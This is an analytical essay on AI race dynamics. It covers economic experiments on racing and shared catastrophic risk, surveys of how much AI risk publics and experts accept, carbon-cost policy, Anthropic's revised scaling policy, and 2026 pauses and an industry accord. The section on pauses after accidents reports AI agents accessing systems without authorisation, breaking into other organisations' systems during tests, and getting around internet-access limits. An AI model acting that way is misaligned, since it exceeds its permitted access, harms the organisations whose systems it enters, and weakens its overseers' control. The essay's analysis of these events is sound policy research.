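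Participants played in pairs. In each round, each player chose between safe development, which moved their company forward 1 step, and unsafe development, which moved it 1.5 steps and paid slightly more. The race lasted at least five rounds, and from then on each round had a 20% chance of being the last. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split the prize equally.

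The winner could then suffer a setback that wiped out everything earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had played unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%. For example, under the 90% maximum, a winner who had played unsafe in half the rounds had a 45% chance of losing everything. Players who tied faced the same risk, but losers faced none.

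| Maximum risk | Players | Expected points each if both always play safe | Expected points each if both always play unsafe | Share of choices that were unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 97 | 59 | 61 | 64% |
| 60% | 105 | 59 | 27 | 56% |
| 90% | 136 | 59 | 7 | 56% |

When the maximum chance of a setback is 10%, two players who always play unsafe do slightly better than two who always play safe, so the 64% rate of unsafe play doesn't indicate recklessness. At the higher maximums, both players lose heavily by racing, but participants still played unsafe in more than half of the rounds. A winner who played unsafe at the average rate would have had a 34% chance of a setback under the 60% maximum and a 51% chance under the 90% maximum.

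Mutual safety is fragile in this game because a tiny lead wins the whole prize. If both players are safe for nine rounds, they tie and get 50 points each. If one of them plays unsafe once instead, that player wins by half a step. Even when the maximum risk is 90%, one unsafe round brings only a 10% risk of a setback, so the player's expected prize rises from 50 points to 90. A tiny lead also wins the whole prize in the race model of Armstrong and colleagues.

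### Did falling behind make players reckless?

Fernández Domingos and Han planned to compare the 60% and 90% treatments, and found no difference. Players in the 10% treatment, which they added later, chose unsafe development more often, by about a third of a standard deviation. It is hard to be sure that the lower risk was the reason, because the treatments ran at different times and 69% of the players in the 10% treatment were South African, compared with 23% in the 60% treatment. The players' attitudes to risk, measured by their choice among six gambles, didn't predict their choices about development.

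Fernández Domingos and Han conclude that players responded more to the state of the race, including whether they were behind, than to the level of risk or their own willingness to take risks. The evidence that players copied their rivals is stronger than the evidence that they responded to falling behind. In one analysis, the odds of an unsafe choice were 2.4 times as high if the rival had just made one. But some pairs may have been more reckless than others throughout, and an analysis that allows for this gives a smaller effect, which narrowly misses statistical significance.

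The effect of position in the race was less clear. When both players had just played safe, being a full step ahead lowered the odds of an unsafe choice by about a quarter. This effect was barely significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another. When a player had just played unsafe, the estimated effect was reversed, with leaders slightly more likely than laggards to play unsafe again. These results only weakly support the theoretical prediction that a laggard will gamble to catch up. Fernández Domingos and Han found these patterns by exploring the data after their planned comparisons had failed, so the patterns need to be tested in another experiment.

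If players do copy each other, that fits the prediction by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues that a firm that credibly slows down will lead its rivals to do the same. It would also mean that one reckless competitor could make the others reckless.

In this experiment, the player who took a risk bore the whole setback, so each player's harm share, in the terms of the basic model, was 1. Since players had no harm to others to ignore, any excessive risk must have come from rivalry or misjudgement. The experiment can't show how much rivalry contributed, because every player had a rival.

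### Losses that everyone shares

In other experiments, the whole group suffers if its members do too little to prevent a disaster. The best known is reported in *The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change* (Milinski, Sommerfeld and colleagues, 2008). Students played in groups of six. Each started with €40 and could put €0, €2 or €4 into a common fund in each of ten rounds. If the fund held less than €120 at the end, they risked losing all the money they had kept. The risk was 90%, 50% or 10%, with ten groups at each level.

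Five of the ten groups reached the target when the risk was 90%, and the other five narrowly missed it. One group reached it at 50% and none at 10%.

If everyone paid a fair share of €20, each player kept €20 for certain. If nobody paid anything, each could expect to keep €36 at a 10% risk, €20 at 50% and €4 at 90%. So the groups that failed at 10% had good reason to accept the risk, and at 50% failing left groups no better or worse off on average. Failing clearly left groups worse off only at 90%, and half of them still failed at that level because each player was better off if somebody else paid.

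A bigger shared danger made these groups more careful. Tan's *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* models two countries racing to deploy AI. In that model, a worse catastrophe doesn't make the countries more careful, because each expects its rival to deploy regardless. The experiment doesn't contradict this result, because the students weren't racing for a prize and their own payments could help prevent the loss. It supports the models in which an actor's restraint lowers the danger.

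### When nobody knows where the danger begins

Unlike Milinski's students, who knew exactly how much they had to pay to be safe, AI developers don't know how capable a system must be before it becomes dangerous. In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2012) tested how much this kind of uncertainty matters, using 400 students in 40 groups of ten.

Each student in a group of ten could buy up to 20 poker chips for the group, the first ten at €0.10 each and the rest at €1. Every chip paid €0.05 to each player. If the group bought too few, each player lost €15 or, in some groups, an uncertain amount between €10 and €20. Some groups knew they needed 150 chips, while others knew only that the number was between 100 and 200. Before buying, the players proposed a group target and pledged their own contributions, but neither was binding.

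| What the players knew | Groups that avoided catastrophe | Average number of chips bought |
|---|---|---|
| Both the threshold and the loss | 8 of 10 | 151 |
| The threshold but not the loss | 10 of 10 | 156 |
| The loss but not the threshold | 0 of 10 | 77 |
| Neither | 0 of 10 | 80 |

A known threshold makes each player's contribution decisive. If nine players buy 15 chips each, the tenth can spend €6 on the last 15 and avoid losing €15. Barrett writes in *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes* that in such cases "nature herself enforces an agreement". But one unreliable player can still make the group miss the threshold. In both groups that failed with a known threshold, a single student bought far fewer chips than promised.

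An uncertain threshold takes away that incentive. Once the group has 100 chips, each further chip cuts the chance of catastrophe by 1 percentage point, which is worth €0.15 to each player. Each player also gets the ordinary payment of €0.05, for a total of €0.20. The chip is therefore worth €2 to the group but only €0.20 to the person who pays €1 for it. The group would do best to buy all 200 chips, but a selfish player would buy none. This is the same uncounted harm as in the basic model, because each player pays the full cost of safety but counts only a tenth of the benefit.

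The students were less selfish than that and bought almost 80 chips per group rather than none. The most common contribution was the ten cheap chips. But 80 chips gave no protection when the threshold was at least 100. Most students in these groups bought fewer chips than they had pledged, whereas 98% of those who knew the threshold bought at least as many as they had pledged.

Barrett and Dannenberg later narrowed the range in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points* (2014). No group avoided catastrophe when the threshold could be anywhere from 135 to 165, or from 140 to 160. When it could be anywhere from 145 to 155, four out of ten groups did. The incentives explain the change, because each chip within the range costs €1 and is worth €0.80 to its buyer when the range is 140 to 160, but €1.55 when the range is 145 to 155.

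Better information sometimes arrives only after a group has begun to act. Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025), in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, ran a version of Milinski's game with 40 groups of six. When players knew that the threshold was $120, 90% of groups paid that much. When it could be anything from $0 to $240, only 30% did. Some groups received a warning halfway through that narrowed the range. After a warning that the threshold was between $84 and $156, 40% paid at least $120, and after one that it was between $108 and $132, 70% did. (With ten groups for each version, the rise from 30% to 70% could be chance.)

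The 30% figure makes the groups without a warning look more reckless than they were. With such a wide range, full safety would have cost the players all their money, and their best joint choice was to pay about $107 and accept a 56% risk. They paid $101 on average, close to that optimum. The groups with the narrow warning did worse by this standard. They paid $124 on average, and a group that paid this much still ran a risk of about one in three, which another $1.30 from each player would have removed.

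These results suggest that, for AI, learning where the danger begins could encourage restraint more than learning how bad a catastrophe would be. But the knowledge may have to be very precise, and the players in these games at least agreed that a threshold existed.

### The missing experiment

No published experiment seems to combine a race for a prize with a catastrophe that strikes every player. *Intelligence Rising*, a role-playing game about the development of advanced AI, comes fairly close. But *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024) reports what three senior facilitators learned from running the game, and does not compare different incentives under controlled conditions.

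Economists have also tested a game in which players claim shares of a fund of uncertain size and get nothing if their claims add up to more than the fund holds. Suppose two players share a fund that has a 60% chance of holding €12 and a 40% chance of holding €20. If both claim €6, they are sure to get it. If both claim €10, each gets €4 on average. But a player who expects the other to claim €10 does best to claim €10 too, because the most they can safely claim is €2. Both outcomes are Nash equilibria, as in a stag hunt.

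*Collective Dangerous Behavior* (Bochet, Laurent-Lucchetti and colleagues, 2013) reported that players mostly made dangerous claims, largely because they were pessimistic about what others would claim. A later version of the work, *Collective Risk-Taking with Threshold Effects* (2015), reported mostly cautious claims, so it is hard to say how common dangerous play is. Both versions found some dangerous claims even in groups where every member disliked risk, so governments could end up in a dangerous race even if all of them were cautious.

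All these games leave out harm to people who have no say, but a 2014 experiment by Oliver Hauser and colleagues, published in *Nature*, included it. Groups of five took money from a pool that passed to the next group only if they left enough in it. When each player decided alone, the groups almost always exhausted the pool, mainly because of a greedy minority. When they voted on how much to take, they consistently preserved it. The results suggest that many people will give up some money for strangers who come after them, but that a few who won't can still exhaust the pool when each person decides alone.

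A direct test for AI would use several versions of Fernández Domingos and Han's race. In one, a setback would wipe out both players' earnings, and in another it would also hit bystanders who made no choices. A third version would have no rival, to show how much risk people take on their own. Each player would need some money to lose at the start, since the loser of the existing race usually earns less than 40p. Comparing the versions would separate the effect of rivalry from the effect of players ignoring harm to others. So far, researchers have tried to do this only in simulations, such as *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*. The experiment could also test Tan's prediction that raising the shared loss doesn't slow a race.

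### From volunteers to governments

Players in the AI race experiment could lose only a few pounds, and people take gambles with a few pounds that they would never take with their lives. The 56% rate of unsafe choices therefore doesn't show how often a government would risk a catastrophe. The comparisons between treatments are more informative. Barrett and Dannenberg's students came from the same university and played for similar sums, yet 18 of 20 groups succeeded when the threshold was known and none of 20 did when it was uncertain. Governments might do better or worse than students with either kind of threshold, but uncertainty would change their incentives in the same way.

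The experimenters also told every player the odds, whereas real governments and companies might underestimate the danger. The results therefore show that groups can fail to prevent a disaster even when every member understands the risk.

Governments act on behalf of other people, which may make them tougher negotiators. In *Humans choose representatives who enforce cooperation in social dilemmas through extortion* (Milinski, Hilbe and colleagues, 2016), groups each elected someone to play a collective-risk game for them. Voters tended to favour selfish representatives, who contributed less than their share and left fairer players to make up the difference. The players can still prevent the disaster if enough of the others contribute more, but relying on others to compensate would work less well in an AI race where a single developer could cause the catastrophe.

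Most of these experiments also used large risks, often 50% or more, whereas many real decisions about AI may involve a risk of 1% or less. Bilancini, Boncinelli and colleagues (2024), in *Cooperation is unaffected by the threat of severe adverse events in public goods games*, found that a slight chance of a severe loss did not appreciably change how much people contributed in large groups, whether the loss would strike them separately or all at once. People may respond to a 1% risk of human extinction much as they respond to no risk, even though it is enormous by the standards of cost-benefit analysis.

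## Surveys of the risk that publics, experts and AI leaders accept

Researchers cannot run an experiment that puts human extinction at stake, but they can ask people about it in surveys. They may ask how likely a catastrophe is, how likely it would have to be before people would rather stop, or whether AI development should slow down. Only the second question measures risk tolerance. Someone who thinks the risk is 20% may want to go ahead because they would accept 30%, while someone who thinks it is 1% may want to stop because they would accept only 0.1%. People may also want AI to slow down because they fear for their jobs. Pollsters often ask about likelihood and pace but rarely about tolerance.

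### Asking people where they would stop

The most direct evidence is a 2025 survey of 933 Australians. In *Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think*, the psychologist Michael Noetel (2026) reports that half of them wouldn't accept even a 1% risk of catastrophe in exchange for solving climate change and living 20 years longer. The median respondent's limit is therefore about 1% or lower, though Noetel doesn't report a median.

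That is far below most of the cost-benefit estimates. On Bostrom's life-expectancy test, a person with 40 years left should accept a risk of up to 33% in return for another 20 years. A 1% risk would take only 0.6 of a year off the resulting 60-year life expectancy. Those who refused may not have calculated this trade-off. They may also have been thinking of humanity's future, doubting that AI would bring the promised benefits, or objecting to a gamble with other people's lives.

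The same survey gives some reason to suspect this. Noetel reports that 94% of respondents wanted AI to be at least as safe as commercial aviation, which kills about 150 people a year. A 1% risk of killing everyone amounts to more expected deaths than 500,000 years of flying. Yet only half the respondents refused a 1% risk of catastrophe, so at least 44% wanted AI to be as safe as flying but didn't rule out that risk. The two answers would be far from consistent even if "catastrophe" meant the death of a tenth of humanity. The survey is therefore better evidence that people want AI to be very safe than that they set the limit at 1% and not 0.01%.

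Noetel also reports that 80% of respondents would support delaying advanced AI by ten years to cut the risk of catastrophe from 5% to 0.5%, and that a majority would support even a 50-year delay. If the catastrophe meant extinction, the ten-year delay would save about 360 million lives in expectation. But at today's death rate, about 620 million people would die during the delay. If AI could have prevented more than 58% of those deaths, the delay would lead to more deaths than it prevented. As Noetel describes it, the question didn't include this tradeoff, and some respondents might have answered differently if it had.

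The informal web poll *Should we build ASI* describes a gamble with a 90% chance of a world without disease, where people live as long as they want and everyone is richer than today's richest person, and a 10% chance that everyone dies. By Jones's calculations with *γ* at 2, this gamble would be worth taking if AI doubled lifespans, but not if it brought only wealth. A vote shows only whether the highest risk a person would accept is above or below 10%, and people who seek out such a poll don't represent the public.

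Some people might refuse to accept any probability of catastrophe from AI. But in a University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) survey, 49.5% of Americans disagreed with the statement that creating AI would be wrong whatever its benefits, so at most about half hold that view. More than a third agreed that not creating AI would be irresponsible, given the potential benefits. These statements cover AI in general, and people might be stricter about superintelligence.

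AI researchers do not seem to have been asked directly how much risk they would accept. In a survey of 475 members of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, 77% prioritized designing systems with an acceptable balance of risk and benefit over directly pursuing AGI. The question did not define "acceptable", so an executive running a 10% risk of catastrophe could give the same answer.

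### How likely people think a catastrophe is

The best-known estimates come from a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers by the research group AI Impacts. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compares these estimates with the views of a Harvard lecture audience. The table also includes forecasters and the American public.

| Who answered | What they estimated | Result |
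|---|---|---|
| 1,321 of the AI researchers, 2023 | AI causes extinction or similarly severe, permanent disempowerment | Median 5%, mean 16.2% |
| Users of the forecasting site Metaculus, March 2026 | AI causes extinction or near-extinction by 2100 | About 3% |
| American adults | AI causes extinction by 2100 | Median 15%, mean 26% |
| 89 people at the Harvard lecture, 2026 | The same as the AI researchers, assuming that companies proceed largely unimpeded | Median 50% before the talk and 70% after |

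The Metaculus figure, from *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), is AI's share of a 5% total risk from all causes. The Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament produced lower estimates of extinction from AI by 2100, with medians of 0.38% among people with strong forecasting records and 3% among AI specialists. For an AI catastrophe that killed at least a tenth of humanity, the medians were about 2% and 12%.

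Small changes to a question can change the answer a lot. In the 2022 edition of the AI Impacts survey, one randomly chosen group gave a median of 10% for extinction or disempowerment caused by human failure to control AI. Another group gave 5% for the same outcome from AI for any reason, although the broader event can't be less likely than the narrower one. Many researchers chose 5% or 10%, so a slightly different group of respondents could have doubled the median. Roussel and colleagues, who base their model's 15% risk on such surveys, note that between 38% and 51% of researchers saw at least a 10% chance of a disaster on this scale.

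Some researchers object to the survey's questions. Tim van Erven, who took part and later regretted it, complains in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that the survey named no mechanism by which AI would cause extinction. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, at least 95% of participants answered each of the two types of question that mentioned extinction, so it is unlikely that only the most worried participants answered them. But worried researchers might have been more likely to take the survey.

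The public's answers depend even more on the format. The research group Rethink Priorities found that Americans' most common estimate was about 1%, although the median was 15%. In an earlier poll by the group, which offered verbal answers instead of percentages, about 66% of Americans chose "not at all likely", though that poll probably asked about a shorter period, which would explain part of the difference. In Roy Morgan's *Growing majority of Australians believe AI creates more problems than it solves* (2025), 25% of Australians said that AI presents a risk of human extinction within 20 years. Taken literally, this is true for anyone who puts the chance above zero, so most people presumably took "a risk" to mean a sizeable one.

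These opinions are not settled either. The Harvard audience's median estimate rose by 20 points after about an hour of talk, conversation and questions. The mean rose by only 6 points, so the jump in the median partly reflects the wide answer ranges. Among those who knew little about the subject, 60% raised their estimates and nobody lowered theirs, while none of the ten self-described experts raised theirs. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) finds that the AI experts least familiar with safety research are the least concerned. This could be because learning about the arguments makes people worried, or because worried people are more likely to study them.

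Estimates of "catastrophic" harm can be higher than estimates of extinction, even when they cover a much shorter period. The estimates above 5% in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* covered only 2025 to 2030, according to MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*. The risks include inequality, so these estimates are little help in judging how likely human extinction is.

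### Whether AI should slow down

In an Economist/YouGov poll covered by Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (2026), 71% of Americans said that AI is moving too fast. Fear of catastrophe may not be the main reason. Gallup (2026) found that 79% of Americans expect AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next ten years, and someone worried about jobs could want a slower pace even if they thought the risk of extinction was zero. In Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a slight majority said that AI was developing faster than they had expected, but this doesn't show whether they wanted it to slow down.

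Poll questions about superintelligence come closer to measuring risk tolerance. Roussel and colleagues cite a Future of Life Institute poll in which 64% of Americans said that nobody should develop superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe and controllable. The institute campaigns for such a prohibition, but Roussel and colleagues say that a Reuters/Ipsos poll supports the result. The Future of Life Institute (2025) also found that a majority wanted expert-level AI either never developed or not developed until it is proven safe.

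Neither poll specifies how much risk counts as "safe". People call flying safe despite some risk of a crash, so the 64% could include people who would accept a one-in-a-million risk and people who would accept 1%. They could also disagree about what would count as proof of safety.

A questionnaire in *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks* (2024) asks people how likely AI is to cause extinction and whether AI progress should accelerate, continue at its current rate, slow down or pause indefinitely. Researchers can compare the answers to see whether people who expect disaster are more likely to want a slowdown, but the answers don't show the highest risk a person would accept. The probability slider also starts at 0%, which could pull uncertain people towards low answers.

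People can tell a pollster that AI should slow down without giving anything up. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain 2026) describes a poll of 3,008 American voters in which 27% thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6% ranked AI among their two most important issues. About nine in ten of those who thought extinction likely left AI out of their top two. Jones estimates that avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each American, so these voters probably either didn't mean their answer literally or didn't think politicians could reduce the danger.

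It may be too harsh to say that voters don't care, because some may expect the danger to arrive decades from now or think that no politician can do anything about it. Researchers could test this better by asking how much extra tax people would pay, or how long they would wait for a cure, to reduce the risk by a stated amount. The answers would still be hypothetical, but people would have to consider what they were giving up.

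### Why the world's opinion may differ from America's

Macdonald points out in *Government light touch regulation* that Australia is a poor guide to how much AI risk the rest of the world would accept, because Australians have little trust in AI. Macdonald cites a 2025 survey of 48 countries in which an average of 42% of people thought AI's benefits outweighed its risks.

People in China and India tend to be more optimistic about AI than Americans are. In a 2024 Ipsos poll, 83% of Chinese respondents agreed that AI products and services had more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 39% of Americans. The Chinese sample was more urban and educated than the country as a whole. A simple average of the two countries is 61%, but weighting by population raises it to about 75%, because China has about four times as many people.

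This doesn't show that Chinese people would accept a higher risk of catastrophe. They might think the danger is tiny, trust their government to control it, or have been thinking of chatbots rather than superintelligence. A seven-point scale from "opportunity" to "risk", such as the one in *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), has the same limitation. Two people could both choose the middle even if one would accept a 10% chance of extinction and the other none.

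People in poorer countries might accept more risk than people in rich ones because they have more to gain from new wealth. In the earlier example, people in poorer countries would accept a 24% risk if they shared AI's wealth, while people in the rich country would accept 7.1%. A worldwide vote might therefore allow more risk than Americans want, but it could allow less if people expected the gains to stay in America or China.

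Even a perfect worldwide poll wouldn't reveal the globally optimal risk, because that depends on how much each person would gain or lose, not just on how many are in favour. Suppose a risky project would make six people $1,000 better off each and four people $3,000 worse off each. The project would win a vote by six to four, but the group would lose $6,000 overall. Voters may also be mistaken about the danger, so correcting their beliefs could change the result without changing anyone's tolerance for risk.

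### Company leaders and their own public

Some heads of AI companies have given high estimates of the risk of catastrophe from AI while continuing to build it. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) quotes Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, as putting the chance that "something goes really quite catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization" at 10% to 25%. *The Economics of p(doom)* attributes similar figures to Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI. However, Altman and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind have both criticised the habit of asking for such a number. Altman has called the chance "not zero", and Hassabis has called it "definitely non-zero" and probably not negligible.

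An AI leader who puts the chance of catastrophe at 20% and keeps building hasn't necessarily accepted a 20% risk. The estimate covers what anyone might do with AI, and he may think a less careful rival would take his company's place if he stopped. He would be accepting the full 20% only if his rivals would stop too. Leaders may also have reasons to exaggerate the danger, to make their product sound powerful to investors, or to understate it, to reassure customers and regulators.

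Taken at face value, Amodei's range is close to the median American's 15%, although that figure covers only extinction. Amodei and the public may disagree more about whether the benefits justify the danger, or whether stopping would help. A company's leaders also keep far more of the gains than most of the public does.

Australians also disagree with their government's approach. Noetel reports that 74% worry it will regulate AI too little and 26% that it will regulate too much. In another question, 72% preferred managing risks to driving innovation. Such majorities may have little effect because, as *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) suggests, the outcome of an issue depends mainly on elites and institutions when the public gives it low priority.

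A gap between leaders and their own public differs from a gap between countries because democracy at home can close only the first. Suppose that American leaders would accept a 10% risk, the median American 1% and the median person in the world 4%. If Americans got the policy they wanted, their country would go from taking more risk than the median person in the world would accept to taking less, without any treaty. But if the median American would also accept 10%, American leaders could represent their voters faithfully and still take more risk than the median person in the world would accept.

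## What governments and companies have done

Governments and companies, unlike survey respondents, give something up when they choose caution. Climate policy provides the clearest record of a government deciding whose losses count. The US government's social cost of carbon is a dollar estimate of the damage that one more tonne of carbon dioxide does. Federal agencies have used it to judge whether new rules on power plants or cars are worth their cost, and officials have calculated it both with and without damage to foreigners.

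### The damage from a tonne of carbon dioxide

The official US estimate of the damage from a ton of carbon pollution was about $50 under President Obama, fell to as little as $1 in Trump's first term and returned to $51 under Biden, according to Scientific American's *Cost of Carbon Pollution Pegged at $51 a Ton*. It fell because the first Trump administration counted only damage in the United States and used a higher discount rate, which gives future damage less weight, according to Inside Climate News' *How Much Does Climate Change Cost?* At a 3% rate, $100 of damage a century from now is valued at about $5 today, compared with about 12 cents at a 7% rate.

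The table separates these effects. Its first two values are the ends of the $1 to $7 range in The Conversation's *What is the social cost of carbon?* The next two come from the Union of Concerned Scientists' *The Social Cost of Carbon Gets an Interim Update*, and the $125 comes from the University of Chicago's *Current U.S. Social Cost of Carbon (SCC) is Behind Frontier Science*. The $190 comes from newer models that the Environmental Protection Agency adopted in 2023, and the Institute for Energy Research also reports this figure.

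| Whose damage counts | Discount rate | Value per tonne |
|---|---|---|
| Americans only | 7% | $1 |
| Americans only | 3% | $7 |
| Everyone | 3% | $51 |
| Everyone | 2.5% | $76 |
| Everyone | 2% | $125 |
| Everyone, with newer models | 2% | $190 |

At a 3% discount rate, counting foreigners as well as Americans raises the value about sevenfold. Cutting the rate from 7% to 3% while counting only Americans also raises it about sevenfold, though this ratio is imprecise because the $1 figure is rounded. The two changes therefore mattered about equally. If we compared dollar reductions instead, whichever change came first would seem to matter more, as in Gan's simulations. For example, leaving out foreigners first lowers the value by $44, and raising the discount rate then lowers it by only another $6.

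Only the treatment of foreigners matches the distortion in the basic model. The American share of the harm is 7/51, or 14%. A world government could discount the future just as heavily.

A US government that considered only harm to Americans would use something like the $7 figure. Trump's first administration did, but Obama's and Biden's didn't, so states don't always ignore harm to foreigners. Obama's and Biden's administrations may still have been acting in the national interest. If avoiding a tonne of emissions costs Americans $50 and benefits them by $7, they lose $43. But they gain overall if their example persuades other countries to cut more than about six extra tonnes.

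Administrations may also choose a value for the social cost of carbon that suits the rules they already want. The Conversation notes that Trump's value was low enough to justify rolling back limits on power plants and vehicles. A high value is easy to adopt, too, since the federal government never charged emitters $51 a tonne.

Trump's second administration has gone further. In January 2025 it disbanded the group of agencies that produced the estimates, and in May the White House told agencies to put no dollar value on the damage unless a law plainly required it. In most decisions the value is now effectively zero. Leaving out harm to foreigners can't explain a value of zero, because Americans' own losses were worth $1 to $7.

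Uncertainty about the right figure is one defence of using zero, but it doesn't make zero the best guess. The Heritage Foundation (2025) objects that the models behind the figure are highly sensitive to their assumptions. Even so, if the damage to Americans were equally likely to be $0 or $14, the average would be $7.

### Anthropic's conditional pause

No government has published a comparable figure for AI, so outsiders have to infer from the actions of governments and companies how much risk they will accept. One of the most informative documents is Anthropic's policy on catastrophic risk. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the earlier version committed the company to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put the necessary safeguards in place before its systems reached the next level of capability. That commitment applied regardless of what other developers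 did.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0*, which took effect in February 2026, replaced an earlier commitment with ones that depend on what competitors do. These new commitments apply mainly to "highly capable" systems, such as one that could compress two years of recent AI progress into one.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has a significant lead | To delay until it can argue strongly that it has contained catastrophic risk, or until it no longer has the lead |
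| All close competitors can make strong arguments for safety | To delay until its own precautions match theirs |
| A competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |
| A close competitor is careless | No specific promise to delay |

Anthropic promises to delay a system if its rivals are far behind, which is roughly when the race models predict restraint. It makes no such promise for the same system if a careless rival is equally advanced. This policy is unusually good evidence that rivalry matters because Anthropic's system can be equally dangerous in both cases, so a belief that the system is safe would not explain the difference.

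In its policy, Anthropic blames a "collective action problem" and argues that if careful developers paused alone, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. A company that cared only about profit could have written the same policy as one that cared only about the world, so the policy doesn't show why rivalry matters to Anthropic.

Anthropic may also justify going ahead by arguing that its systems add little to the risk other developers already pose. That may be true if terrorists can already get the same help from a rival's system. The argument is less convincing if any system might escape human control. If four developers each ran an independent 5% risk, one of them stopping would lower the total by 4.3 percentage points, nearly all of its own 5%. Anthropic requires its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, to approve any decision in which this kind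 of argument plays a major role.

The theory can also explain the timing. A company gives up little by promising to pause while dangerous capabilities are years away, but more as they approach. In February, Anthropic said that the situation it feared, in which one developer paused while others continued, had not yet arisen. So it changed its promise before it had to give anything up to keep it. It may also simply have learned that its old rules were too rigid, which is the reason it gives for replacing fixed lists of safeguards.

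The change was smaller than it might appear. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an essay by someone who pushed for the change, points out that Anthropic had always been free to revise its policy and had warned that it might do so if competitors didn't make similar commitments. Anthropic (2026) clarified in April that it can still pause whenever it thinks it should. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect since July, still has an appendix of commitments related to competitors.

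### Pauses after accidents

In July 2026, a large number of OpenAI's AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, accessed the AI platform Hugging Face without authorisation. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) calls this the most notable of several such breaches. In August, OpenAI announced that it had paused part of its latest models' training for two weeks, and it delayed its largest planned training run until the end of the month. Anthropic's models had also broken into other organisations' systems during tests. In an August post, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, Anthropic said it had paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

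OpenAI paused again in September after an agent got around limits on its internet access. Reuters then reported that the company had shelved a model planned for October because the model hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

The simplest race models don't predict any of this. In the original model of Armstrong and colleagues, two teams that know they are level take no precautions at all. The pauses are evidence against that model, but they are consistent with models in which a short delay reduces a team's expected payoff only slightly. In Gan's simulation, a laboratory that falls a month behind two equal rivals loses about 2.75% of its expected payoff, so a two-week delay would lose it about 1.4%. For a company worth $1 trillion, that is $14 billion. Such a pause would be worth the money if it reduced the chance of a $150 billion loss by ten percentage points.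 OpenAI paused only part of its training, so its cost was probably lower.

A company could lose a lot from another break-in. Customers might leave, victims might sue, and according to Baker Botts, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer protection law, is already investigating several leading AI companies. A selfish company could therefore pause to protect itself. It could also pause because it learned from the accident that its systems were more dangerous than it had thought, or because its managers cared about the people they might harm. Companies with these different reasons would act differently when a danger is severe but has not yet caused a visible accident. A company protecting only itself would have much less reason to pause if the loss would fall mostly on outsiders.

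### Calls to slow down

On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. ANI, an Indian news agency, reported that he proposed three steps: putting independent evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of development across the industry, and cooperating globally. Anthropic committed unilaterally to the first step. Elon Musk posted "Dario is right", and Sam Altman agreed with the call for pacing and said OpenAI would match Anthropic's commitment on evaluators.

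This is roughly how you would expect companies in a race to behave. Each can accept evaluators without slowing down much, but wants its competitors to slow down too before it gives up much progress. Evaluators could also make cheating easier to notice, as Fudenberg and Koh suggest.

But companies might also ask for rules because they would hurt smaller competitors. Baker Botts reports that the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, has warned against letting companies use safety concerns to win regulations that create an anti-competitive "moat". The kind of rules companies ask for could help distinguish these motives. Requiring expensive paperwork from every developer would protect the leaders, whereas limiting how fast the largest companies can advance would constrain the leaders most.

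Mark Zuckerberg implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, though he said Meta had delayed one of its models over safety and security concerns. He may have thought the danger was specific to that model. A company that is behind also has a selfish reason to oppose a common rule, since holding everyone to the same pace would make it harder to catch up.

President Trump refused to slow AI development. Before meeting President Xi Jinping of China, he said of AI, "I want to leave it exactly where it is", according to Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026). The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) says he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership in AI. This motive fits the enmity models. A large U.S. share of AI's benefits could also explain his position,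 since many of the leading AI companies are American.

He may simply think the danger is small. In December, the White House repeated its assessment that recent discoveries by AI companies "do not present an immediate and widespread threat" to cryptography, though that covers only one kind of danger. He may also dislike regulation in general. His administrations also removed limits on carbon dioxide, even though countries gain nothing by emitting it first. Rivalry with China could therefore strengthen a policy he would have chosen anyway.

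The White House has also responded to the danger. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) notes that in June the president ordered a voluntary system for the government to examine advanced models before their release.

### The White House accord

On 29 September, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page Accord on Super Intelligence. His administration now uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general. The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence* quotes the accord's four requirements. Each company must monitor its models for dangerous capabilities and for attempts to access other systems in unintended ways. It must also have an internal team check these controls, hire an independent auditor or evaluator to assess them, and put an independent board committee in charge of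 oversight.

The accord has no legal force, though Trump called it "morally binding". According to Mondaq's *Trump's AI Accord*, it sets no penalties, assigns no federal agency to supervise it, and doesn't name the auditors or specify what they must test. It also doesn't limit how fast the companies may develop AI. The text says that "over time, it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations."

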